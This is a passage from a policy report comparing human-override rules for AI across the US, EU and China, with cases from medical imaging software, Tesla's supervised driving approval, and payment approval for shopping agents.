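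Software that reads medical images needs authorisation in both markets whether or not a doctor checks the result, so override requirements do not cause these waits.

The role a maker gives the doctor has more effect on the work before the application. An assistive product can launch while doctors still catch some of its mistakes, but an autonomous one needs evidence that it is safe without them. Oxipit introduced ChestEye, its assistive product, three years before the autonomous ChestLink. Vara's software entered clinical use in 2019, was certified as an independent second reader in October 2025, and was certified for autonomous use 11 months later. Some of that time went into improving the models and building the business, but Vara says that its seven years of monitoring made the autonomous certificate possible. In both cases, the assistive version helped the company gather experience for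 the autonomous one.

The FDA may make this link between autonomy and evidence more explicit. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images, and invited comments on how to assess devices that use it (FDA, 2026). According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper ranks risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for strong monitoring afterwards. This would suit a product like Vara's and could bring autonomous software to market sooner. The paper is not yet policy, but Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming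 year.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A maker that changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the maker can describe in advance. The plan lists the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then release a listed update without a new application if the update passes the tests in the plan. The first plans date from 2020, before Congress expressly authorised them.

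The clearance for qXR-Detect includes such a plan, according to *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai* (Hall, 2026). Suppose the maker of a similar product expects hospitals to buy a new brand of portable X-ray machine. Under its plan, the maker will retrain the software on images from that machine, test it on 1,000 expert-labelled images, and release the update only if it detects every type of finding at least as well as before. If the new version passes, the maker can ship it the same week, but if it misses more collapsed lungs than the old version, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

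To have the software report normal X-rays without a doctor, the maker would need a new application with evidence for that use. The change falls outside the plan, even if the model stays the same, because the FDA authorised the product to assist a reader, not to replace one. Such plans therefore speed up improvements to the model but not the removal of human override. The AI Act's provision for planned changes works similarly.

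The plans can also leave different markets with different versions of the same software for a time. The FDA's approval of a plan does not bind a European notified body, which may have to assess the same update separately. American hospitals could then get the retrained model months before European ones.

### Whether doctors improve the result

Large screening studies give the best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, where the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. Screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. Final results in January 2026 also showed slightly fewer cancers between screening rounds, which are often cancers that screening missed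 (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76). The trial supports replacing the second reader in most cases, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, covered 461,818 women. Nora Eisemann and colleagues, including Vara staff, published it in 2025. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. They could also see its "normal" label and decide otherwise, so PRAIM did not test the autonomous mode that Vara now sells.

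The software's alerts led to more cancer diagnoses and fewer recalls than the radiologists' challenges to its normal results. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. This happened 3,959 times among about 260,000 women. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also requested further discussion of 8,032 mammograms that the software had labelled normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

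Both numbers matter for a rule on human checks. The 20 women benefited because a doctor overruled the software, and an autonomous system with the same threshold could have missed their cancers. But doctors recalled about 95 women for each of those cancers, compared with fewer than three for each cancer found through the alerts. The software probably missed more than these 20 cancers, since a radiologist who has seen the word "normal" may look less carefully.

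In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Requiring a doctor to confirm each result would have given patients little protection from those errors.

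Training did not stop wrong AI advice from lowering doctors' scores in a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors given deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73% overall, compared with 85% for those given unaltered advice. The cases were artificial and the group was small, but the doctors knew that such models make mistakes.

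Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases when they could use the language model GPT-4, and 74% without it. The model alone scored about 90%. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so a doctor who overrules one on a written case is now more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This result is harder to apply to real patients, because somebody first has to examine them and decide what to write down.

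A rule that requires a doctor's check therefore needs to specify more than a signature. In PRAIM, the radiologist judged the image first and the software flagged any disagreement afterwards, which is a sensible order. A regulator could require that order, at least for difficult cases, and have makers test before launch whether doctors catch planted errors. The testing would take time, but it would give a better idea of whether the human override works than the FDA's fourth condition, which requires only that doctors have the means to review the advice.

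Reading every image that is very likely to be normal may not be the best use of scarce radiologists' time. A programme could instead have them read a random sample of the mammograms the software has cleared, without telling them which ones it cleared. Like the supermarket chain's random checks of rejected applicants, this could reveal a fault sooner than waiting for cancers to appear.

It would also keep the radiologists in practice. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres began using it to spot polyps. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But if doctors lose skill this way, radiologists at a screening site that switches back to human reading after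 years of automation may miss more cancers than they used to.

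## Tesla's supervised driving system in the United States, Europe and China

Drivers using Tesla's assistance system have far less time to correct a mistake than a radiologist reading a scan. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and in cities, and changes lanes and turns at junctions without the driver's confirmation. The driver watches and steps in when something goes wrong, which makes the driver a human on the loop. Tesla calls the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the United States and now offers it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

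American customers could use Tesla's supervised driving system years before Europeans. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first in the EU to approve it, on 10 April 2026, and eleven more EU countries have since accepted that approval. EU governments may vote on 15 December on allowing it throughout the bloc. The requirement that a human be able to override the system comes from vehicle law, because Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars.

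### How the driver stays ready to take over

In its explanation of the approval, RDW describes how the car checks on the driver:

1. While the system is on, sensors check that the driver is watching the road and could grab the wheel at once. The driver's hands do not have to be on it.
2. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives warnings, and the driver has to show that they are paying attention. The warnings must include a mix of images, sounds and vibrations, according to the electric-car site Electrek (2026).
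3. If the driver remains inattentive, the car eventually locks them out, and they cannot switch the system on again for a while.

The lockout discourages drivers from looking away, so that someone is ready to steer or brake when the car makes a mistake. It does nothing to correct a mistake already in progress.

Taking over is harder when the driver's hands are off the wheel. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), points out that the driver first has to move their hands to a steering wheel that may be turning by itself, while still watching the traffic. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs one extra second to grip the wheel intervenes about 28 metres later.

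Traficom adds that the system sometimes reacts faster than a person can. Drivers therefore have to anticipate mistakes, because they may be too late if they wait to see them. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management".

### Approval before sale or checks afterwards

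Because carmakers in the United States certify their own cars, Tesla can send customers there new software without prior approval. The road safety agency NHTSA steps in only afterwards. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million American cars that had been on the road for years, because the agency considered the safeguards in Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, too weak to keep drivers attentive. Tesla added more warnings through a software update.

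American authorities are still asking whether the safeguards are good enough. After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

Tesla's system needs type approval before it can launch in the EU. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year for vehicles and components, including driver assistance systems. An approval from one EU country is normally valid in all of them, but only if the product meets the common rules, which Tesla's system does not fully do.

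### Regulation 171 and the exemption for new technology

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, sets the common rules for systems that steer and control speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. It requires these systems to monitor the driver's attention. According to Traficom, the current rules generally require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, although an authority can approve hands-free systems for motorways.

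Tesla's system departs from the rules in several ways:

- Drivers may take their hands off the wheel in cities and on country roads.
- The car starts manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on those roads while the driver's hands are free.
- The car may follow the speed of other traffic if it is unsure of the speed limit.
- The software works as a single "end-to-end" system, while the rules assume separate functions for tasks such as steering and speed control.

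Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to show that its product is at least as safe and as clean as the rules require. One country can then grant a provisional approval valid only on its own territory, and other countries can choose to recognise it. Ford used the same procedure for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on motorways.

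The European Commission has to authorise the approval before it becomes valid throughout the EU, after a vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where national governments are represented. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a vote in favour requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also end the existing national approvals, after six months according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

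An authorisation would affect other carmakers too. Under Article 40, the Commission would have to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. This wider effect helps explain why governments are cautious about the vote.

### From American customers to a vote in Brussels

Tesla gave a test version of its supervised driving system to a small group of American customers in October 2020. In November 2022, it opened the system to everyone in North America who had paid for it.

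| Date | Step towards EU approval |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Tesla and RDW begin a joint test programme |
| February 2026 | Tesla is due to show that the system meets the requirements |
| 10 April 2026 | RDW approves it for the Netherlands |
| 5 May 2026 | The EU committee discusses it without a vote |
| 30 June 2026 | The committee discusses it again without a vote |
| October 2026 | The expected vote slips to December |
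| 3 November 2026 | RDW announces that it has approved changes to the system |
| 15 December 2026 | The committee meets, "with possible vote" |

Tesla repeatedly named dates that RDW had not promised. In November 2025, RDW confirmed that it and Tesla had a schedule for February but said they might not meet it. The expected approval date then moved to 20 March and finally to 10 April, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). RDW also asked Tesla's fans to stop calling its offices.

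Three days after the approval, RDW told Reuters that it had notified the Commission of its plan to seek EU-wide approval (*Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*, 2026). At the committee's meeting in May, Nordic officials questioned how the system handled speed limits and winter roads, and whether its name misled customers (*Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*, EV Magazine). Meanwhile, individual countries began to recognise the Dutch approval. Lithuania and Estonia were among the first, and Italy, the largest so far, joined in November.

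The December meeting was first scheduled for 1 December, then for 7 December, before the Commission settled on 15 December. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, notes that nobody gave a reason for the changes. The committee could also discuss the system again and leave the decision until 2027.

The vote could be close. The twelve countries that have approved the system have about 28.7% of the EU's population, according to Faisal. France, with about 15%, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, and Germany, with about 19%, has said it supports approval. If all 14 countries vote yes, they would represent roughly 62.5% of the population, and Tesla would still need at least one more country and another 2.5% of the population.

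### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW published some figures in June 2026, after questions in the Dutch parliament. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW would have had to average 600 km/h to drive that distance itself in 3,000 hours, so most of the kilometres must have come from Tesla's own test cars.

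RDW compared those cars with recent Teslas without the system. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the company's statistics. The comparison is weak evidence about human override, because professional test drivers know they are supposed to catch the car's mistakes and probably watch more closely than a commuter who has used the system every day for six months.

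By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", in the words of RDW, which did not define the term. In late November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene in any such incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

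The 24 million kilometres provide good evidence against frequent dangers but little evidence about rare ones. If no serious incident occurs over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, at the usual 95% confidence level. Roughly one person dies per 200 million vehicle-kilometres on Dutch roads, which works out to about 0.1 deaths per 24 million kilometres. The absence of deaths over that distance therefore does not show whether the system is safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

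RDW also weakened its safety claim. In April it wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it wrote, without explaining the change, that the system was "at least as safe as" the others. The later wording is closer to the legal requirement, since Article 39 requires only an equivalent level of safety. RDW credited driver monitoring in both versions, so its case depends heavily on whether that monitoring works.

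Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish authorities safety statistics that independent researchers consider misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). Outsiders can't easily settle whether it did, because RDW treats much of the file as commercially sensitive. RDW has made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of yearly.

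### Whether drivers can supervise a capable system

The most persistent critic is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, which objects mainly to the driver's role. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise a system less well the more capable it appears, because their attention drifts when they have little to do. ETSC thinks monitoring can reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

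This is the automation bias that the hiring and medical experiments looked for, but drivers have much less time to correct a mistake. A recruiter who trusts a ranking too much can reopen the application a week later, while a driver who has seen the car handle the same junction correctly 200 times has a second or two to notice that it is about to go wrong.

ETSC cites a US investigation that ended in March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, concluded that drivers' overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise. The crashes are therefore evidence about how drivers supervise hands-free systems in general, not about Tesla's software. The board's head said such systems serve mainly as convenience features.

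ETSC's questions to RDW would be a good basis for a test of human override. In the questions, reproduced in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC asked how the car determines that a driver's hands are available, whether it needs one hand or both, and what it does if the driver is holding a phone. ETSC also asked how much hands-free driving slows people's reactions and how RDW assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use. RDW's public explanations do not answer these questions in detail.

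Other objections concern the car's driving and the committee's procedure. NHTSA is investigating whether the American version runs red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare or something else impairs its cameras. Dutch users have filmed the European version crossing solid lane markings. ETSC also objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and that Europe has no independent crash investigator like the American board. It wants a public discussion before any vote.

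ETSC's strongest argument is that evidence about ordinary drivers is missing. Its argument from American investigations is weaker, because RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable one-to-one. The same caution applies to the American safety figures that Tesla cites to Europeans.

### Speed limits and the changes Tesla made

Much of the argument between governments has been about speeding. The approved system let drivers set a "speed offset" of up to 50% above the limit, so a driver in a 50 km/h zone could allow up to 75 km/h. The car still adapted to the situation and would not necessarily drive that fast. According to Traficom, Tesla justified the feature by saying that the car might misread a limit and that keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic.

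In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. Sweden and France also had concerns. Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026) describes speeding as one of the main obstacles to approval and reports that it delayed the vote from October to December. Germany's transport ministry and Tesla met in September and agreed on a maximum of 10% above the speed limit.

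RDW approved the changes Tesla had requested on 3 November. According to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the maximum speed offset fell from 50% to 10% and now returns to zero each time the car starts. Other speed functions are off by default, and the name also changed. RDW did not have to amend the approval document because the original conditions still applied.

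Jakobi reports other changes that do concern the driver's supervision. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers earlier. Both changes make it more likely that the driver can take over in time. Holding the wheel also removes the extra step that worried Traficom, but the rule applies only at speeds that are illegal on most European roads.

The speed offset, by contrast, gave the driver more control over the system. A driver who sets it to 40% overrides the car's default of keeping to the legal limit. Human control can also make a system behave worse, and governments wanted drivers to have less control of this kind.

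*La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the changes satisfied France, whose transport minister had refused the system in July. The French ministry has also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond promptly to drivers' feedback. ETSC was not satisfied and asked governments on 1 December to vote no. *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (San Vicente, 2026) reports measurements in Brussels in which the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road in 30 km/h zones, though this count does not show by how much. Under the new cap, a driver can still allow 33 km/h in these zones.

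The Netherlands submitted a revised list of modifications on 10 November. In a letter of 27 November, the European Commission wrote that Tesla's system still needed modifications to remove safety concerns. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission has not officially published the letter and that the required changes remain unknown. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December that he still expected approval. He also said that the system was seven times safer than a human driver, but offered no evidence for the figure.

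### How much of the delay came from driver supervision

Dutch customers waited about three years and five months longer than most North American buyers, from November 2022 to April 2026. RDW's assessment took only about the last 18 months of that wait. For most of the time before that, UN rules had no category for an assistance system that drives through cities, and Regulation 171 took effect at about the time the Dutch tests began. Tesla also had to adapt its software to European roads.

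RDW has not said how much of the 18 months it spent on driver monitoring. It must have spent some of that time checking whether the car detects an inattentive driver. But it also had to examine how the car behaves in heavy traffic and bad weather, which it would have done even if Tesla's drivers had kept their hands on the wheel.

A hands-on version would probably still have needed an exemption under Article 39, because the system's end-to-end design and the way it sets its speed also departed from the rules. Tesla would have had to change those features as well to avoid the procedure. Hands-free driving may therefore have had float, in the sense used in the invented project schedule earlier. It took work, but the other exemptions could have held up the launch just as long.

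Tesla would have launched later if drivers had no duty to supervise, because it would have had to prove that the car could handle emergencies and reach a safe state by itself. It could offer its system in the Netherlands in 2026 because the driver is there to catch the system's mistakes. Assistive medical software reached the market before autonomous versions for much the same reason.

| Period | Main causes of the wait | Part played by driver supervision |
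|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to autumn 2024 | No suitable UN rules; software not yet adapted | Probably small |
| Autumn 2024 to 10 April 2026 | Dutch assessment of the whole system | Real, but nobody has published its share |
| April to October 2026, outside the recognising countries | Speed, winter driving, the name, manoeuvres started by the car, driver monitoring | One issue among several |
| October to 15 December 2026, outside the recognising countries | Mainly speed limits | Small, judging by press reports |

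Lane changes that the car starts by itself are difficult to classify because they are a driving function but also change the driver's role. An authority has to check that the car detects other traffic before it moves over, and the driver has to notice a bad lane change instead of approving each one. If Tesla had made drivers confirm every lane change, as some systems do, it might have removed one of ETSC's objections, but it would have given up much of what its customers pay for.

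In Finland, Traficom's review covered both kinds of concern. It looked at whether a driver could get back to the wheel in time, but also at slippery roads, overtaking on bends, worn vehicles and the speed offset. In June, Traficom had not decided whether to recognise the Dutch approval. Only part of the review time should be counted as override delay.

### What the wait may have cost Tesla

The Dutch figures allow a rough upper limit on the revenue that Tesla had to wait for. If all 40,000 cars had a subscription at €99 a month, Tesla would take in:

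40,000 × €99 = €3.96 million a month

Over an 18-month assessment, that comes to about €71 million. The real figure must be much lower, because many owners do not subscribe, some paid for the system in a single sum when they bought the car, and there were fewer suitable cars in 2024 than in 2026. If the €99 includes the 21% Dutch sales tax, Tesla keeps about €82, which lowers the monthly limit to €3.3 million.

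An estimate of what the override duty cost should include only the part of the delay caused by driver supervision. If supervision accounted for three of the 18 months (an illustrative figure), the limit would be just under €12 million. If the other exemptions alone would have caused the same delay, the limit would be zero.

Estimates for other countries are smaller or more uncertain. Finland has around 6,500 suitable cars, so at the same price subscriptions there would bring in at most about €640,000 a month. Subscriptions may matter less to Tesla than car sales, because some buyers may choose a Tesla for this system or put off buying one until it is available. Stan notes that Tesla has called approval key to raising its European sales. Nobody has published a figure for how many sales Tesla lost because of the wait.

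### Two versions of one system

Tesla's system is the clearest case so far of a version made for a particular market. RDW states that European cars use software with different functions from the software in American cars. Since November, the differences have also included the cap on speeding and the requirement to hold the wheel at high speed, both of which Tesla introduced to win over European governments.

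The American and European versions may grow further apart with each update. Two days after RDW approved version 2026.3.6, The Next Web (2026) reported that Tesla was preparing version 15. The report said its model would have ten times as many parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. American customers can receive such a version as soon as Tesla considers it ready. In Europe, RDW would presumably need to examine such a different model first, since drivers would have to learn to recognise new kinds of mistakes. Small changes can move faster, as the November update did.

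The new name is part of the override mechanism as well as marketing, because a driver who believes the car is "full self-driving" has less reason to watch the road. Germany's transport ministry considered the old name misleading. Tesla still uses it in the United States, with "(Supervised)" added.

### Assisted driving in China

China also expects the driver to supervise, but it controls software updates more tightly than the United States does. A February 2025 notice from two government agencies requires carmakers to file an update with the industry ministry before sending it to customers, and to get permission first if the update changes the vehicle's approved technical characteristics. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the ministry also told carmakers not to test unfinished driving software on customers and not to advertise assistance systems as self-driving. Tesla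 had done both in the United States, where it introduced its system as a test version with "Full Self-Driving" in its name.

The ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard for assistance systems in September 2025, with a proposed start in 2027. Cars would have to detect both when drivers take their hands off the wheel and when they take their eyes off the road, warn inattentive drivers, and lock out those who ignore the warnings. The European rules have a similar sequence of warnings and lockout, but the hand-detection requirement could make the hands-free driving that RDW approved harder to offer in China.

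In February 2025, Tesla began to offer some Chinese owners assisted driving on city streets, in a more limited form than in the United States, and it soon dropped the name Full Self-Driving there. By May 2026, its Chinese website called the system Tesla Assisted Driving and promised more functions later, Matta reports. In November 2025, Musk had hoped for Chinese approval in February or March 2026. Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, according to Claims Journal. The day before, Musk had said he still expected Chinese approval that month.

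Driver supervision is unlikely to be the main reason for the wait in China. Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies already offer assisted driving in cities, and their drivers have to supervise it too. Unlike its local rivals, Tesla had trouble training its software on video from China. In January 2025, Musk said that China would not let the company send video from its cars abroad for training, while the United States would not let it do the training in China. Such data rules and export controls would have caused a delay even if Chinese law had required nothing of the driver.

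| | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Who checks before launch | Tesla | RDW, then the EU committee | The industry ministry |
| Software updates | No prior approval | RDW assesses changes that affect the approval | Filing first, and permission for some changes |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | Available | Approved in 12 countries; EU vote pending | Reaching some cars since 4 December |

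## Consumer chatbots and agents: human approval of payments and human takeover of conversations

Most AI agents that consumers use are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, so Article 14 will not apply to them even after its duties begin. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps by itself. Examples include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Other laws can still require a person to act. European payment law often requires the customer to approve what an agent buys, and Chinese regulators have proposed requiring a person to take over some chatbot conversations.

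*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. But most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its job. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen and rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. An agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds is not high-risk unless it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions.

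A general assistant can move from one group to the other within a day. A café owner might have an agent order milk in the morning and rank 30 applicants for a barista job in the afternoon. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the owner could in principle face obligations meant for software companies. It is unclear how strictly authorities would apply this. Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents as of early 2026. People who use an agent only for private purposes have no duties as deployers.

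### Two factors, one amount and one payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The rule has applied since September 2019, so it was not written with AI agents in mind. The customer's bank or other payment provider must check at least two of three factors:

- knowledge, something only the customer knows, such as a PIN;
- possession, something only the customer has, such as a registered phone;
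- inherence, something the customer is, such as a fingerprint or a face.

The factors must come from different categories, so a password and a PIN together are not enough. They must also be independent, so that learning the PIN does not give a thief control of the phone.

For online payments, the approval must apply to a specific amount and payee. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 requires the bank to show the customer both, and the approval produces a code that works only for that combination. If a hotel raises its price from €180 to €210 after the customer approves the payment, the code becomes invalid and the customer has to approve again.

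This puts a human in the loop, because no money moves unless the customer acts. Payment law is also more precise than Article 14 about what the person must see, but it covers only the amount and the payee. The bank does not have to show what the customer is buying.

The bank may skip the check in several situations. The main exemptions for online purchases are:

| Exemption | Condition | Example |
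|---|---|---|
| Low value | Up to €30, until a limit of €100 in total or five payments since the last check | Dishwasher tablets for €12 |
| Low fraud risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the payment provider's fraud rate | Shoes for €89 |
| Trusted payee | The customer has put the shop on a list held by the bank | Weekly groceries |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and payee each time; the customer approves the first payment | A streaming subscription |

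The second exemption makes human approval depend on measured risk. For card payments, the provider's fraud rate must be no higher than 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. The bank can always ask for approval, and it has some reason to, because a customer generally bears none of the loss from a fraudulent payment if the bank did not require approval.

Customers authenticate when they set up an agreement that lets a shop initiate later payments, such as a variable monthly bill. They do not have to authenticate again for each payment. If a later charge is unreasonably high and the agreement did not state the exact amount, the customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks.

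### An agent buys a washing machine

If a customer in Lyon asks an agent to find a washing machine, and the agent chooses one for €640 from a shop that is not on the bank's trusted list, none of the exemptions applies.

1. The customer states a budget and the width of the space in the kitchen.
2. The agent compares models, puts one in the shop's basket and fills in the delivery address. Payment law doesn't require a person to act here.
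3. At checkout, the bank sends a request to the customer's phone, showing €640 and the shop's name.
4. The customer approves with a fingerprint. The registered phone counts as possession and the fingerprint as inherence.
5. The bank releases the money, and the agent can go on to arrange delivery.

The law requires human involvement only in the third and fourth steps. If the agent had bought only the dishwasher tablets, the bank could have let the payment through without asking anyone.

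American federal law has no comparable general requirement. It mainly limits the customer's loss afterwards, for example to $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. The law is less clear about who should pay when an agent had permission to shop but bought the wrong thing.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service with a security check for every purchase by an agent. The customer reviews the items, the total and the selected card, and must then approve the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one.

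The customer therefore acts at about the same point in both countries, in Lyon because of the law and in Chicago because of OpenAI's policy. The American customer may have a better chance of catching a mistake, because Wallet displays the items, while a European bank's request can show only €640 and the shop's name. If the agent had picked a machine that was too wide for the kitchen, the request in Lyon would look normal. The customer could still return the machine, since EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days.

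The two versions may diverge later. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants to give agents more control over purchases. In the United States, OpenAI could loosen its own rule with a software update, although the card networks would presumably have a say. In the EU, any automatic purchases would have to fit the exemptions.

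These payment rules do not require any authority to approve an agent before it launches. Financial supervisors check the banks, which have run such authentication systems for years. A company that wanted its own fingerprint check to count would need banks to accept it, because the banks remain responsible for authentication. Getting that acceptance could delay the launch, but the company can also launch the agent without its own payment service and leave the check to the customer's bank.

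Wallet is not available in Europe. It requires a US-issued card, and OpenAI extended it to cheaper subscriptions in December only for users in the US (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of subscribers to learn, which explains the choice of subscription but not the restriction to US users. Wallet also faces obstacles unrelated to human approval. Some retailers ban AI agents, and others may block them by accident or mistake their purchases for fraud.

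### Where Dots and Muse are available

Both agents reached the EU in December 2026, after launching in the United States in September.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 29 September | 2 December | 2 December | Every Wallet purchase; other actions depend on the user's settings |
| Muse | 8 September | Late November | 7 December | The task, before Muse carries it out |

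The dates given for dots apply to individual subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots were available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, including in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes this as their first appearance in Europe. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (October 2026) reports that European customers with a Business Premium account already had access, while Pro subscribers did not and had no date for getting it. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots remain unavailable to organisations whose ChatGPT workspace keeps its data in the United Arab Emirates.

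Muse reached Canada on 18 September, only ten days after its American launch (Blake, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK followed in late November and the EU two weeks later. The EU launch is open to adults, and most tasks are free. Local shopping and travel partners and a version for Meta's AI glasses are to follow.

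OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots started on the company's most expensive individual plan because they needed a lot of computing power and because a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people used them. More efficient models later made the cheaper plan possible. These reasons do not explain why a Pro subscriber in Paris waited nine weeks longer than one in Chicago, and Forlini reports no reason for that gap. The coverage of Muse's launches does not give Meta's reason for their order either. The waits therefore cannot be attributed to override requirements, data protection law or any other particular cause.

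Users of both agents can decide in advance how much to delegate. A user chooses what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts and "Custom Rules", in which users set their preferences.

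Meta's agent Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does only what the user has approved, according to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Sentinel is software, so it is not a form of human override, though it can make the user's decision more effective.

### A person takes over from the chatbot

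In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The draft would require a person to take over the conversation from the AI and notify guardians if a user ever mentioned suicide, according to *China drafts world’s strictest rules to end AI-encouraged suicide, violence*.

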